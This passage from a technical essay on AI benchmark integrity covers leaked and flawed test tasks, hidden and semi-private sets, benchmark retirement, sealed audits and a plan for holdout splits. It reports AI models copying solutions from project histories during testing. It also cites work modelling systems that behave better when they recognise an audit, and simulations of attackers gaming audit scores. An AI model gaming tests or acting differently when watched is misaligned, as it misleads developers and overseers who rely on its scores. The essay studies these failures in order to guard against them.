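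The new order is also uncertain. The 3.2-point lead amounts to 16 tasks. If the two agents' results differed on 100 tasks and a fair coin decided which agent solved each one, the agent now ahead would lead by at least 16 tasks about 7% of the time.

The number of rank changes is a poor measure of the damage, because many agents are only a few tasks apart. Yu and colleagues found that UTBoost's tests lowered the average score by 0.7 points and changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98. With the SWE-ABS tests, all 30 agents changed rank and the correlation fell to 0.82, so the broad order remained, though agents with similar scores often changed places.

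Running all the developers' tests did not change the ranking of the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied. But LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands would shrink from 7.2 points to 2.2 if every patch that behaved differently from the developers' version counted as wrong.

For a promotion decision, the safe margin derived earlier is the highest possible false-accept rate times the share of tasks that the incumbent fails. If that rate is 44% and the incumbent scores 78.8%, the margin is 0.44 × 21.2, or 9.3 points. By comparison, the five leading agents were within 2.4 points of each other on the official tests.

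## How benchmark operators and developers guard against these failures

Operators of public benchmarks mostly protect them by keeping tasks secret and replacing those that become known. This helps against exposed items and repeated feedback, but it doesn't correct a verifier's mistakes, and secrecy can make those mistakes harder for outsiders to find. A team with its own holdout set can use the same measures and can also record who has seen which task, which the operator of a public benchmark can't do.

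### Public, semi-private and private tasks

Kaggle divides its test tasks into two parts, while ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, so it has to send them to the companies' servers. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set. During ARC Prize's 2026 Kaggle contest, the standings are based on the semi-private set and the final winners on the private set, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

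ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has 120 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that they may leak because commercial models have already processed them. ARC Prize requires the companies behind these models not to retain the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But when scores on both sets are near 100%, the gap disappears whether or not any tasks have leaked.

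When outside developers submit a system, ARC Prize accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results roughly agree. The two scores may differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, because the sets differ in difficulty by different amounts. If the 120 tasks in an ARC-AGI-2 set were a simple random sample, a system that truly solves half of such puzzles would score more than three points too high or too low about half the time. Matching the difficulty of the two sets reduces this error. The rule doesn't exclude a system that has trained on both sets, since both scores would be high.

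ARC Prize limits how often developers can learn from the semi-private set. It chooses which models to test, runs each evaluation once for at most $10,000, and tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. Fewer submissions weaken the majority-vote attack. On 500 yes/no questions with random labels, the attack gains about ten points with 50 submissions and about three points with five. However, when a model is tested only once, a lucky run counts as much as a typical one. The Ladder and Thresholdout limit what each submission reveals rather than the number of submissions.

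Keeping the tasks secret doesn't ensure that two scores are comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize now reports separate results for its own harness and for one that uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations.

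### Who can see a hidden set

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 338 problems, of which only 12 are public. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and has the solutions to most of them. Epoch AI also admits that it should have told the contributing mathematicians about this arrangement more clearly.

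In the first version of FrontierMath, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 problems completely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the comparison could miss a large effect. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points. When only the solutions are withheld, a developer could also have other mathematicians solve the problems.

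A hidden test set can still have errors in its answer key. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models then scored higher, while their ranking stayed similar. Most of the errors had probably made the verifier reject correct answers, and outsiders had little chance of noticing because so few of the problems were public.

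SWE-bench Pro divides its 1,865 tasks into three sets with different levels of access, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The first set, of 731 tasks, is public. Another 858 tasks come from other public software projects, but Scale Labs publishes neither the tasks nor the results on them. The remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale Labs publishes the scores but not the tasks.

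| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |

The last row's private score comes from the software company Morph. The gaps for GPT-5 and Muse Spark are about three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they don't prove that the models had seen the public tasks, because the startups' code may be harder. The 858 held-out tasks would make a fairer comparison, since they also come from open-source projects.

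The public projects in SWE-bench Pro have licences such as the GPL, which Scale Labs expects to discourage companies from training on the code. But a licence can't stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

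### Dated and refreshed tasks

LiveCodeBench records when each programming-contest problem was published, so a developer can score a model only on problems published after the model's training data ended. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions. Both methods guard against testing a model on questions it saw in training, but an agent with web access may still find a published solution to a recent problem.

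New tasks can also be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose the incumbent scored 70% on the spring tasks and the candidate scores 66% on the autumn tasks. The candidate looks worse, but if the incumbent would get only 62% on the autumn tasks, the candidate is four points better. The developer therefore has to run both systems on the new tasks. Someone also has to write and check new tasks for every refresh, and people have had little time to find errors in them.

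### Retiring a test

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and exposed tasks as the reasons. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most of the flaws were tests that required a particular implementation or checked for something the issue didn't mention. If none of the flawed tasks could be solved from the description alone, a system with no other information about them could score at most about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

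The two problems reinforce each other, because when the tests require an unstated detail, a system that has seen the solution passes where an equally capable one fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a particular release of Django.

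OpenAI looked for more exposure by having GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks, though this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. OpenAI advises benchmark authors to password-protect their files and include canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the files and remove them from training data.

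OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The next day, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because it had been copied from a project before the developers fixed the bug.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Since the engineers looked only at flagged tasks, they would have missed weak tests that the filter overlooked.

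Retiring a benchmark also ends a series of comparable scores, and not everyone does it at the same time. Epoch AI, for example, still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*).

A test can also stop being useful, even without a leak or error, when systems solve nearly all of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which has 41 private problems. That leaves about one problem on which a better system could beat it, but the betting test described at the start requires at least eight such wins.

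### Sealed audits

Developers can protect an audit set from adaptation by using it only once, after the loop has ended. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) analyse an agent that earns a reward whenever its error on a sealed audit set falls and loses the same amount when the error rises. The agent cannot influence which audit tasks are chosen and learns only what the auditor releases.

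If E₀ is the average error at the start and E_T the average error after T rounds, the rewards add up to

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_T₋₁ − E_T) = E₀ − E_T.

When the auditor counts losses as well as improvements, the intermediate changes cancel, so the agent can't keep increasing its total by repeatedly getting worse and better again. It could if the auditor counted only improvements. In one experiment, a system alternated between two states, and its improvements added up to 1.42 although the net change was −0.07. For a promotion loop, this is a reason to compare the first and last systems directly instead of adding up the gains recorded at each promotion.

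If the error measured on a finite audit set is within Δ of the true error for every system the loop could produce, measured progress exceeds true progress by at most 2Δ, because the measurements of the first and last systems can each be off by up to Δ. The number of rounds doesn't appear in this bound, but more rounds let the loop produce more possible systems, and Δ grows slowly with their number, as in the one-bit bound described earlier. The bound is too loose to be useful if the system is a neural network large enough to memorise the audit set.

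Mittal and Gupta also simulated an attacker that submitted 8,000 queries about 200 audit tasks. When the attacker received exact scores, its measured progress exceeded its progress on fresh tasks by 3.24. This false progress was about twice the allowed 2Δ of 1.64, and it passed that limit in all 20 runs. It fell to zero when the attacker received only a single result at the end, and also when scores were rounded. But the majority-vote attack still works when scores are rounded to whole percentage points, so rounding probably worked only against this attacker. Scoring each query on a different random sample of the audit tasks reduced the false progress to 1.37, which is within the limit but still large.

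A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) models this with a failure rate p in use, a probability d that the system recognises an audit task, and a share ε of failures that it avoids when it does. The audit then measures a failure rate of

p(1 − dε).

With a true failure rate of 10%, an 80% chance of recognition and half of the failures avoided, the audit would report 6%.

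The paper proposes auditing real work. Before the tasks arrive, the auditor secretly chooses a random sample of them and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the choice without revealing it. The system handles all its tasks as usual. Afterwards the auditor grades the sampled ones and reveals the choice, which anyone can check against the code. Because the choice is secret until then, the system can't treat the sampled tasks differently, so the measured failure rate is unbiased. Sampling from the tasks in use also removes the distribution shift for that period. The drawbacks are that the operator has to keep records of real work and that the answers have to be graded without an answer key.

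### Records of who has seen what

In a long project, people forget which tasks they have looked at. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes this problem in a personal project on recognising songs in concert recordings. Each time Meiklejohn opens an evaluation, a permanent record shows the system version and scoring rules involved.

Once a developer has used a task's result to change a system, the task can't provide independent evidence about the changed system or any later version that inherits the change. Deleting the result, starting a new branch of the code, or asking another agent to repeat the test doesn't fix this. For example, if a developer reads a failed holdout task while working on version 7 and adds a rule to the prompt in response, the task counts as used for version 8 and everything built on it. The developer can still use the task for debugging, or for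 a question that doesn't depend on anything they learned from it.

Files derived from a task need the same treatment as the task itself. Meiklejohn's project deleted 1,120 derived files after two failures, one of them a leak between training and test data. An integrity check had compared two stored values, which matched, but both came from the same contaminated calculation.

The memory an agent saves between sessions can also contain test tasks. In the robotics experiments in *SEAR* (2026), the researchers wanted to give new agents notes from earlier ones without revealing the test instructions. One library of notes quoted a hidden instruction word for word. Another matched 27 of the 160 instructions in one benchmark, so the researchers couldn't use it. An exposure record therefore has to cover an agent's notes and logs as well as what people have read.

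Removing tasks that developers have inspected can distort the comparison between the incumbent and the next candidate. If the incumbent solves 900 of 1,500 tasks and developers inspect and remove 100 of its failures, its score rises from 60% to 64%. The next candidate can no longer gain on the incumbent by solving those 100 tasks, but it can still fall behind on any of the 900 that the incumbent solved. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing at random which tasks to inspect.

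### What each guard leaves open

| Guard | Failure it addresses | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private parts | Adaptation to published scores | Fewer tasks behind each score | Exposure before the split |
| Hidden tasks | Exposed items | Outsiders can't check the tasks | Verifier errors; access by sponsors and model providers |
| Submission limits | Answers leaking through total scores | Less feedback for honest developers | Several accounts sharing results |
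| Dated or refreshed tasks | Exposure in training | Constant writing and checking | Changes in difficulty; solutions on the web |
| Retirement | Exposed, broken or nearly solved tests | The end of a comparable series | Flaws in the replacement |
| Sealed audit | Adaptation during the loop | Tasks that give no help in development | Verifier errors; distribution shift, unless the sample comes from use |
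| Exposure record | Used tasks returning as evidence | Bookkeeping and a shrinking holdout set | What the base model saw in training |
| Hand-graded passes | False accepts | Expert time | False rejects |

### A plan for 3,000 tasks

Suppose a team has 3,000 labelled tasks, a random sample of the work its users bring. It wants to run an automated loop that tests one candidate per round with REUSE. Before the first round, it divides the tasks at random:

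| Part | Who sees it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 open tasks | Developers and agents, including answers and individual results | Finding failures and screening candidates |
| 1,500 promotion tasks | Only the testing program, which reports "promote" or "reject" | Deciding on each candidate |
| 500 sealed tasks | Nobody until the loop has ended | Comparing the first and last systems once |

If candidates and incumbents differ on 10% of tasks, Sun and colleagues' formula gives a smallest detectable gain of 2.6 points in round 1, and 4.4 points in round 10 after two promotions. The team should therefore combine small improvements before submitting them. Moving the 500 sealed tasks into the promotion set would lower the round-10 figure to 3.8 points. Keeping them for the final check is worth the 0.6-point loss of sensitivity because that check is the only measurement the loop couldn't influence.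 To keep the final evaluation from becoming a target, Guo and colleagues also separate it from the hidden tasks used to decide on updates.

When the loop ends, the team freezes the last system and runs both it and the first system on the 500 sealed tasks. Suppose the first passes 230 (46%) and the last passes 260 (52%). Each score has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Comparing the two systems task by task is more precise. If only the last system passes 65 of the tasks and only the first passes 35, the gain is 6 points, plus or minus 3.9.

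Experts then grade 200 randomly chosen passing answers from the last system. If they find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the share of its passes that are wrong, or about 0.8 points of its 52% score. Four errors would raise the limit to about 4.5%. With no errors, this system's false-accept rate could be at most 1.6%, but the rate could be almost 12% for a system that passed 90% of tasks.

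The team may then make four claims about tasks drawn in the same way, each with 95% confidence:

- Every promotion raised the true pass rate, provided that nothing but the decisions reached the loop.
- The final system passes between 47.6% and 56.4% of such tasks.
- It passes between 2.1 and 9.9 percentage points more of them than the first system.
- At most about 1.5% of its passing answers are wrong by the graders' standard.

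Each of the four claims has up to a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that all four are true is at least 80%. To turn the third claim into one about tasks actually solved, the team would also have to grade some of the first system's 270 failed answers. If the verifier had wrongly rejected 15 of those answers and none of the last system's, half of the six-point gain would disappear.

The margins assume independent tasks. If many of the 3,000 tasks come from the same few software projects, the team should keep all tasks from each project in the same part and expect wider margins.

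The 500 tasks can be used for only one final check. If the result is disappointing and the developers read the failures to find out why, those tasks become part of the open set, and the next final check needs 500 new ones.
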